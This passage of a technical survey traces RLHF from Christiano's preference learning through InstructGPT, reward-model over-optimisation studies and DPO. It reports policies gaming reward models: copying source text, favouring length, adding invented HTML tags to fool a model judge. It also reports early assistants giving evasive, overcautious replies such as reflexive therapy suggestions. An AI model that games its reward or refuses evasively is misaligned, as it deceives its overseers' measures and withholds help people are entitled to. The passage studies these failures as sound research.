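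| Task | Human comparisons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but often below training on the true score |
| Backflips by a hopping robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
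| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time |

The last three tasks had no existing reward function, and the researchers did not know how to write one. Each took about an hour of human feedback. In the ordinary version of Enduro, where the aim is to overtake other cars, an agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the game's own score. An agent that steers at random rarely overtakes and so rarely earns points, but labellers gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

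These agents had an environment even though they lacked a reward. The game engine moved the ball when the paddle hit it, and the physics simulator toppled a robot that leaned too far, so an agent could discover the consequences of its actions without human help. The Enduro agent that kept level with traffic saw 4 million frames, roughly 3,000 for every comparison. Many games and robotics tasks end the episode when the agent dies or falls over, which reveals something about the goal, so Christiano and colleagues hid those endings from the agent.

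Exploration still caused difficulties. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) points out that an agent exploring at random visits few kinds of situation, so the clips look alike and a person can convey little by comparing them. The remedy was to start the agent with demonstrations from human experts, much as MIXER started from supervised training.

The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, the reward model had only examples of an untrained agent's play and learned only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

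### From comparisons to scores

A comparison says which of two responses is better, but a policy gradient needs a number for each. Christiano and colleagues bridged this gap with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives response A a score s_A and response B a score s_B, and predicts the probability that a person prefers A:

P = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

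*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula by modelling an inconsistent judge, who perceives each response's score plus some random noise and picks the response with the larger total. The formula follows if the noise has a Gumbel distribution. This is the Gumbel-max trick from the previous section, applied to a person's choice of response instead of the choice of a token.

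Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 69%. To train the reward model, developers compare this prediction with the labeller's actual choice. Let m be 1 if the labeller chose A and 0 if the labeller chose B. The loss is:

loss = −[m · log P + (1 − m) · log(1 − P)]

If the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller chose B, the loss is larger, at −log 0.31, or 1.17, because the reward model gave B the lower probability. The slope of the loss with respect to s_A is P − m, which is −0.31 if the labeller chose A and 0.69 if the labeller chose B. Training therefore raises A's score a little in the first case and lowers it more sharply in the second. The slope for B's score is the same with the opposite sign. Backpropagation then carries both slopes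 through the reward model to its parameters.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 100 to both gives 101.2 and 100.4, which are still 0.8 apart, so the prediction is still 69% and the loss is the same. The comparisons therefore can't determine where zero lies. For language models, the added constant could differ from prompt to prompt, because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. Zeng and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward becomes unique only if the score of a reference response is fixed.

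The arbitrary constant does not affect which policy is best, but without a baseline it can make the gradient estimates much noisier. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues normalized the reward model's output to zero mean and constant standard deviation. Subtracting a separate baseline for each prompt also removes a constant that varies between prompts.

Multiplying the scores, unlike shifting them, changes the prediction. Doubling them to 2.4 and 0.8 raises the predicted chance that A is picked from 69% to 83%. The gap between two scores therefore reflects how predictably people choose as well as how much better one response is. The original gap of 0.8 fits a population in which everyone is unsure and picks A 69% of the time, but it fits equally well one in which 69% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. The reward model learns one score per response in both cases, so it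 treats lasting disagreement between people as noise. A single score per response also cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

Labellers also misclick. When the score gap is very large, the basic formula predicts the choice with near-certainty, so a single misclick produces a huge loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%.

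### GPT-2 and the disappearance of the simulator

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to text. The policy was a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. For each prompt, a labeller picked the best of four of its responses, and the reward model learned from these choices through a four-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula. The policy then generated about 2 million responses for the reward model to score, while a KL penalty kept the policy close to the original model.

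Training no longer used a game engine or physics simulator to compute the consequences of the policy's outputs, but it still worked by the labellers' standard.

| Task | Human choices | How often labellers preferred the trained model to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a story in a positive tone | 5,000 | 88% |
| Continue a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 86% |
| Summarise a Reddit post | 60,000 | 96% |
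| Summarise a news article | 60,000 | 91% |

The two style tasks used few labels compared with the 5,500 comparisons for a single Atari game. GPT-2 had already been trained on a lot of cheerful and descriptive prose, so it probably only needed to learn which kind of writing to favour. The reward model also started as a copy of GPT-2, with a new final layer to output a score, so it did not have to learn English from the labels.

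Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of collecting labellers' choices. In *offline* collection, labellers judge only samples from the original model. In *online* collection, they keep judging samples from the policy as it changes, and developers periodically retrain the reward model. Online labellers act most like an environment, because they react to what the policy has just learned. The two methods did equally well on the style tasks. For summaries, labellers preferred the online policy to the offline one on 65% of news articles and 64% of Reddit posts, although the Reddit figure in the paper's introduction is 71%.

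That result is suggestive but not strong. Training runs varied a lot, and the researchers could not afford to repeat runs with human labellers. In the same evaluations, the Reddit model with 60,000 labels lost to one with 30,000 on 60% of posts, which is hard to explain except as noise. The Pong results independently support using fresh labels, but the offline reward model there was trained only on the behaviour of an untrained agent, whereas GPT-2 could already write.

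Online collection was also unpleasant to run. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that labelers typically had to return labels within about 30 minutes, which left little time to check them. A bug in any component stopped the whole process. The researchers concluded that it would be better to collect a large batch of labels, train on it, and then collect another batch from the new policy. Batches would also make it easier to choose informative comparisons, a problem that many later papers studied.

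### Summaries that copied

The summarising models learned to copy. They mostly lifted whole sentences from the source text, even though nothing in their design encouraged it.

| Model | News: sentences copied | News: accurate summaries | Reddit: sentences copied | Reddit: accurate summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 8% | 6 of 30 | 4% | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on human choices | 98% | 29 of 30 | 71% | 26 of 30 |
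| Supervised on human-written summaries | 16% | 19 of 30 | 3% | 8 of 30 |
| Supervised, then trained on human choices | 30% | 20 of 30 | 6% | 11 of 30 |

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Labellers had instructions to penalise false statements but none about copying. GPT-2 already copied occasionally before this training, and the copied sentences were usually true, so the training reinforced copying.

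But the original copying rate can't fully explain the difference. The supervised model copied about as often as GPT-2 on Reddit posts and twice as often on news, yet the same kind of training left it copying far less. One possible reason is that the KL penalty kept the policy close to the supervised model, which had learned to paraphrase.

The second explanation is that the labellers favoured copying. They preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written ones on 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts. OpenAI's researchers disagreed, finding the human summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. They suspected that labellers in a hurry had picked whichever summary copied, as a rule of thumb. Labellers also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the trained model's summary on 60% of news articles and 55% of Reddit posts.

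The agreement figures are consistent with this suspicion. Two of the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but labellers agreed with one another, or with a researcher, only 38% to 46% of the time. Choosing the best of four at random would produce 25% agreement. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) later criticised work on learning from pairwise preferences for not evaluating how reliable those preferences were. That criticism is too harsh for Ziegler and colleagues, who did measure agreement, though only after the policy had learned from the labels.

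Whichever explanation matters more, the learning algorithm worked. The policy found responses that the reward model scored highly, and the reward model had captured what labellers rewarded. The failure came from the difference between what the labellers rewarded and what the researchers wanted, which better search would not have fixed.

A coding mistake demonstrated this even more clearly. During one run on the positive-tone task, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy trained to produce whatever labellers liked least. This would normally have led to gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy kept writing fluent English. The instructions had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The labellers could see what it was writing but had no way to stop it,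 and the researchers, who were asleep, discovered the problem only when training had finished. The researchers suggested that any labeller should be able to halt a run, as workers can on a Toyota assembly line.

### What the reward model is needed for

The common explanation that RLHF needs a reward model because human labels are not differentiable conflates two steps of training and is wrong about both.

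In the first step, developers fit the reward model to the labels by ordinary supervised learning. The label is the constant m in the loss, so training never needs its derivative.

In the second step, the policy learns from scores. A person could supply these, because the score-function estimator uses only their values. Kreutzer and colleagues made this explicit in the eBay study, where they treated the customer's rating as a black box. That experiment failed because the ratings were bad, not because they were non-differentiable. In the TED study, using 800 human ratings directly improved the translations, though by only half a point. The Heidelberg researchers had also shown in 2016 how to learn directly from comparisons.

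People can't supply enough scores. Ziegler and colleagues used about 2 million responses in a single training run. At 30 seconds each, scoring them would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Training would also have to pause after every batch of several hundred responses while labellers scored it. Christiano and colleagues called direct human rewards "prohibitively expensive" for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They estimated that a reward model cut the human effort roughly a thousandfold. With that reduction, an Atari run cost about $36 in labels at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing.

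Ziegler and colleagues also ran a test in which they replaced the labellers with a program that rated how positive a text was, so every sample had an exact score. They trained one policy directly on those scores and others on a reward model that had seen only a limited number of the program's choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the reward model worked nearly as well as the direct scores. The reinforcement learning algorithm did not differentiate the reward in either case, so the reward model helped by reducing the number of judgments needed, not by supplying a gradient.

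The reward model provides a gradient from the judgment back to the text, but sampling the text still blocks the gradient from reaching the policy. In Christiano's experiments, a game engine or physics simulator also turned the agent's actions into the clip, and the training method treated it as a black box. All three research groups used policy gradients, which relied on the reward model's score but not its gradient.

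A labeller can recognise a strange new response as nonsense, but a reward model that replaces the labeller has to extrapolate from old labels. A policy trained on the model's scores for long enough will produce responses for which the model extrapolates badly, which leads to over-optimisation. A mild case had already appeared in the eBay study, where one system's estimated customer ratings improved while its BLEU score stayed flat, because the estimator overrated translations with major faults.

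### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

The 2019 design is still in use. According to the RLHF Book, the online edition of Lambert's textbook, developers usually start with the language model produced by supervised fine-tuning and train it on pairs of responses to output a single score. The pairs cover many prompts, responses and labellers. Zeng and colleagues' tutorial of October 2026 still presents the Bradley–Terry likelihood as the standard way to fit that score.

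The largest change since the translation experiments is that reward models now start from language models trained on trillions of words. They need labels to learn which qualities people prefer, but not to learn how to recognise those qualities in text. The estimator for TED talks, by contrast, was a small network that overfitted easily, and its predictions correlated only weakly with translation quality, at about 0.22.

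The reward model and the policy are usually separate networks, even when they start from the same one. Ziegler and colleagues tried to combine them and failed, because the imbalance between 60,000 labels and 2 million training episodes was too large for one network. According to the RLHF Book, the best methods for training reward models are not yet well established and depend on the application. The book also describes a narrower role for reward models than they had in 2019. They now mainly shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, while programs that check answers supply the reward for much of the training in mathematics and coding.

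## 2020 to 2022: optimising against a reward model that can be wrong

A reward model has to score unusual responses by extrapolating from the ones that people happened to compare, so its scores can be wrong. In chess, a program that tries a strange opening still gets a correct result, because the rules determine who won whatever the moves were.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compares two answers, both written by people, to a user's question about how US presidential elections work. One admits to not knowing and suggests Google. The other is fluent and detailed but states that there are 270 electors, when there are 538. Reward models at the AI company Anthropic scored the fluent answer much higher. They had been trained only on text from language models, not people, which may explain why they failed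 so badly.

An error like this does no harm if the policy never writes the overrated response. But training favours any response that scores well, whether it is good or just overrated, so overrated responses become more common as the policy is optimised harder for high scores.

### The objective with a KL penalty

The usual defence is to keep the policy close to the model whose responses people judged. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, defined the full reward for a response y to a prompt x as:

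R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model writes it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model writes a certain response one time in 1,000, and the policy now writes it one time in 10. The ratio is 100 and its natural logarithm is 4.6, so with β = 0.1 the response loses 0.46 points. A response that the policy writes less often than the reference model does gets a small bonus instead.

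Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the KL divergence, which is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. Training therefore maximises:

J = average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The derivation of the score-function estimator assumed that the reward does not depend on the policy's parameters, but this penalty does. The dependence adds a term to the gradient, the average slope of the log-probability, which is zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the gradient on average. The training program can therefore treat the penalty as part of the reward.

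Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy exploring by discouraging it from settling on a single kind of response, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model saw in training. The drawback is that it also penalises excellent responses that the reference model rarely writes. (The objective has an exact solution, which later methods used to avoid reinforcement learning altogether.)

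Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with the penalty applied to each token and added a third term, a weight γ times the average log-probability of ordinary pretraining text. Without this third term, reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French–English translation. Adding it greatly reduced these declines, and labellers liked the answers about as much as before.

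### Three projects that trained on human comparisons

| Project | Human judgments | Largest reward model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 comparisons | 6.7 billion parameters in the main experiments | Labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size |
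| InstructGPT, general instructions | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | 6 billion | Labellers preferred the largest model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples |
| Bai and colleagues, open-ended chat | About 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness | 52 billion | Crowdworkers preferred the final model's responses to professional writers' about 57% of the time |

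Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix the labelling problems that had led OpenAI's 2019 models to copy text from their sources. They collected labels in large batches, trained the labellers and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than researchers agreed with one another. Labellers preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written ones partly because they were longer. After a correction for length, they still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time.

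The reward model was itself biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, whereas people preferred it 76.4% of the time. A policy can exploit even a modest bias like this.

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise a policy against the reward model before its summaries got worse. They trained several policies with different values of β and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked them less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. Unlike most later measurements of over-optimisation, this one used human judges, though the reward model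 was an early version.

InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of the labellers who produced its training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. Labellers agreed about 73% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. But these tests used responses similar to those in the training data, and the policy's responses become less similar as it is trained.

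Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found that treating these comparisons as separate examples made the reward model overfit in a single pass, because they overlap heavily, so they processed all the comparisons for a prompt together.

Bai and colleagues went further in collecting fresh labels. For about five weeks, they retrained the reward model and the policy roughly once a week. Crowdworkers talked with the new policies and chose the better of two replies at each turn, which added 22,000 comparisons. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so the team deployed several versions at once to keep the data diverse.

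They then ran a controlled test of whether the newer data helped. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the start of the project. They trained another on the same number, split equally between the start, a stage at which an early reward model picked the best of several samples, and the weekly updates. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model. This is stronger evidence that newer data helps than OpenAI's noisy results from 2019, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates.

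The team also split their earlier comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one of the two. Both reward models gave it similar scores for about 150,000 training samples, after which the one it was trained against scored it higher than the other did. This test probably understates the problem, because two reward models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. Crowdworkers also preferred the weekly models by less than the reward model predicted.

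Over-optimisation also led some early models to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. In the harmlessness data, crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two replies. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid but had few examples of thoughtful refusals, so models could easily score well by being evasive.

### Measuring over-optimisation with a stand-in for people

Collecting enough human labels to map over-optimisation precisely would be far too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the "gold" model and defined its score as the truth.

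The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller *proxy* reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

They optimised in two ways. The first, *best-of-n sampling*, generates n responses to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, without changing the policy. The second was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy gradient algorithm used to train InstructGPT. They mostly ran PPO without a KL penalty.

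The researchers measured each method's distance from the initial policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues had found that reward rises roughly linearly with d for much of training. They attributed this to reward growing in proportion to a small policy change, while KL divergence grows with the square of the change. For best-of-n sampling, the researchers calculated the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 samples.

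These curves fitted the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b · log d)

The constant a describes the initial improvement and b describes how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. Both differ between the two methods. For best-of-n sampling, R peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Take a = 1 and b = 0.25 as an illustration. The gold score then peaks at d = 2, or about 150 samples per prompt, and drawing more samples makes the chosen answers worse. For reinforcement learning, R peaks where log d = a/b − 1. (That curve cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

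The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 samples, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies delayed the decline. As the number of parameters grew, b fell smoothly, while a stayed nearly constant for reinforcement learning. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, but training on the same comparisons four times had no effect.

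Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and the larger policy did not over-optimise more. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

They also found that, at any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending training early would have done. They warned that this result could depend heavily on training settings, but Bai and colleagues also suspected that their own very small penalty (β = 0.001) might be unnecessary.

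KL divergence is also a poor way to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also discusses why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. A response that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points better than average. Choosing higher scores still improves quality, so random error of this kind cannot produce a decline.

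A decline requires a pattern that holds in the training data and fails outside it. If longer answers were better in every comparison used to train the proxy, the proxy may reward length without limit. The policy then produces answers much longer than anyone wants. The researchers had observed this in other experiments, and they attribute the b term mostly to failures like it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

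### What a gold model cannot show about people

The gold model is more consistent than human labellers because it always gives the same answer to the same comparison, while InstructGPT's labellers disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. The gold model also shares an architecture with the proxies, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between reward models could make the results misleading.

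A larger limitation is that the gold score is correct by definition. The experiment measures the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. That second gap caused the copied summaries of 2019, and a policy could match the gold model perfectly and still fail in this way.

The human evaluations by Stiennon and colleagues also showed a rise followed by a fall, so over-optimisation is not an artefact of the synthetic design. But a developer can't use the fitted constants to work out how far to train against a reward model built from human labels. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the models they tested could not do.

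### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a response that one model overrates may get a lower score from the others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine their scores.

Suppose the five models give response A scores of 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0 and 5.0, and all give response B a score of 2.3. The last score for A is probably an error.

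| Method | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.60 | 2.30 | A |
| Lowest score | 1.90 | 2.30 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.88 | 2.30 | B |

The mean still lets one wildly wrong model decide the outcome. The other two methods are *conservative*, because they mark a response down when the models disagree about it. (Disagreement can also help developers choose which responses people should judge, which is a different use of the same information.)

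Coste and colleagues again used a gold model, but also tested with 25% of its labels reversed to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The conservative methods showed no over-optimisation with up to 12,500 samples per prompt, but using the ensemble's mean score led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy.

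Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the conservative ensemble methods reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles on human preference data and found clearer limits to them. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Models of the same size had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models pretrained with different seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time, and reinforcement learning made them disagree more.

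Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single reward models. But pretraining takes the most compute, and even fine-tuned ensembles need extra memory and computing, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out.

Combining scores from several reward models also requires a common zero, which comparisons don't provide. Without one, the lowest of five scores may come from a model whose scores all run low. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulled the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

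No ensemble corrected mistakes that all its members shared. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and chat assistants overused formulaic layouts. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out, but the policy converges on the one that is optimal for the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

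### Preferring flat peaks to sharp ones

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the KL penalty. They assume that similar responses have similar true quality, so if a reward model gives two nearly identical responses very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. A sharp peak in the reward therefore suggests an error, and a policy on a broad, flat peak should be safer.

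Around a sharp peak, small changes to the policy's parameters change the expected reward a lot, so the gradient is large. The proposed objective penalises the squared length of the gradient:

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

Here J is the expected reward without a KL penalty, and γ sets the strength of the new penalty. To estimate the penalty's gradient, the training program computes the policy gradient, takes a small trial step in that direction, recomputes the gradient there and compares the two. Both computations can use the same sampled responses. In one experiment, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses. The method still uses the score-function estimator.

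Ackermann and colleagues trained small models from the Qwen 2.5 family to follow instructions and measured how often a judge preferred their answers to reference answers:

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
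| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty won at every size, though by less than two points for the smaller models. The judge was GPT-4.1 Nano, which had also supplied the preference labels, so these figures measure agreement with a language model, not people.

The difference was larger when another language model scored answers to school mathematics problems. Without a penalty, the policy learned to get high scores by adding unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. True accuracy reached 55.5% with the KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty.

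They also tested a milder change that keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. In a summarisation task with a gold reward model, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty did not achieve as high a win rate. After the reward levelled off during this training, the gradient, the sharpness of the peak and the reward model's error fell together, as the theory predicts.

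The theory covers continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, and needs a measure of distance that is hard to define for text. A reward model could also be wrong across a broad, flat region, where a gradient penalty would do little to help. A general preference for longer answers might be an example. The researchers saw no such region in their experiments, but they warn that in such a case the method could cause the problem it is meant to prevent.

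### When retraining helps and when it fails

Unlike these remedies, fresh labels add information about human preferences, because people can judge the responses that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If developers cover the same total distance d in k equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each, the gold score rises by b · d · log k more than it would in a single round. Going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which the researchers had not tested.

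*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold model as the labeller. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was safest, because policies that carried on from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

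Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, identify a way in which this loop can go wrong. The policy's responses become the reward model's next training data, so changing the policy also changes the future reward model. Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's parameters after retraining. The chain rule then gives:

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ/dθ)

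Standard training computes the first term and ignores the second, which they call the steering term. They argue that the policy then exploits the reward model's errors and that retraining on the resulting data reinforces those errors, a process they call *alignment collapse*.

Accurate new labels could make matters worse if the reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences. A sufficiently flexible model should learn from the labels that it has overrated a response, but one that is too simple may correct that error only by creating another, which the policy can exploit next. This would fit Gauthier and colleagues' small-scale experiments, in which collapse was most likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true reward.

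Their remedy, *foresighted policy optimisation*, adds an approximation of the steering term to the reward. In the simplest case, where the reward model learns from numerical ratings, the correction for a response is proportional to:

−(r − u) · s

Here r is the current score, u is the response's true value, and s measures how sensitive the score is to the reward model's parameters. The correction lowers the score of an overrated response and raises that of an underrated one.

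A developer who knew u would not need a reward model, so the practical version uses how the latest retraining changed the score. If a response's score fell from 3.0 to 2.5, the method treats the response as still overrated and lowers its score further.

The researchers tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model over 500 rounds, with another language model in place of human labellers. A third model compared the answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The version with access to the true preferences beat standard training on 63.2% of questions, excluding ties. The practical version won 54.6% on the same basis, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. Its advantage is small, and the evidence for it is modest.

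These win rates show that the alternatives did better than standard training, but not that standard training had collapsed. The researchers also trained only the final layer of the reward model, which limited its capacity and may have made the problem worse than it would be in practice. In their small-scale experiments, a larger reward model substantially improved standard training without any correction.

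## 2023 to 2025: training on comparisons without sampling, and why sampling returned

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford used it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to train a language model directly on human comparisons. This removed two compute-intensive parts of preference fine-tuning, the separate reward model and sampling during training. Their method, DPO, is ordinary supervised learning. It spread quickly, but controlled experiments in 2024 found that policies usually performed better when trained on their own samples. This was puzzling because those samples came with no new human judgments.

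### The best policy under a KL penalty

Written out in full for a single prompt, the objective is:

J = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The reward r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), so the two sums combine into one:

J = −β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

The quantity π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their total, the normalising constant Z, fixes this:

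π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

J = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so training can only affect the last term. That term reaches its best value, zero, only when π equals π*, so the best possible policy is π*. Zeng and colleagues point out that the same formula appears in the theory of human choice, where the penalty can represent a person's limited capacity to process information.

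In the earlier example, response A has a reference probability of 0.8 and a reward of 0, and response B has a reference probability of 0.2 and a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies A's probability by exp(0) = 1 and B's by exp(2) = 7.39, which gives 0.8 and 1.48. Dividing each by their sum, 2.28, gives A a probability of 0.35 and B a probability of 0.65. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce B every time.

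If the reference model writes B only one time in a million, the formula still multiplies B's probability by about 7.4, so the best policy writes B about seven times in a million. Better search would not help, because B would stay this rare even if the optimiser had examined every possible response. B would become as likely as A only if its reward were 6.9 points higher than A's, or if β fell to about 0.07. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

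The formula describes the best policy but doesn't give a practical way to generate text from it, because Z has a term for every possible response, and there are too many to add up.

### Turning the formula round

Rafailov and colleagues got rid of Z by solving the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β · log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · log Z

In this reading, every policy is the best policy for some reward, which we can compute from the policy's probabilities up to a constant. The log-ratio term is the policy's *implicit reward*. In the example, it is 0.59 for B and −0.41 for A. Both values are below the true rewards of 1 and 0 by 0.41, which is β · log Z. The gap between them is therefore exactly 1, the same as the gap between the true rewards.

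The Bradley–Terry model uses only that gap. When two responses answer the same prompt, β · log Z appears in both rewards and cancels. Substituting the implicit rewards into the usual loss for a reward model gives the DPO loss, where y_w is the response the labeller chose, y_l is the one the labeller rejected, and σ is the sigmoid function:

loss = −log σ(β · log[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β · log[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)])

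With a reward gap of 1, labellers choose B over A 73% of the time. Given enough such choices, the loss is lowest for the policy that writes B 65% of the time, the same policy the formula gave. Training reaches this policy without computing Z or any explicit reward.

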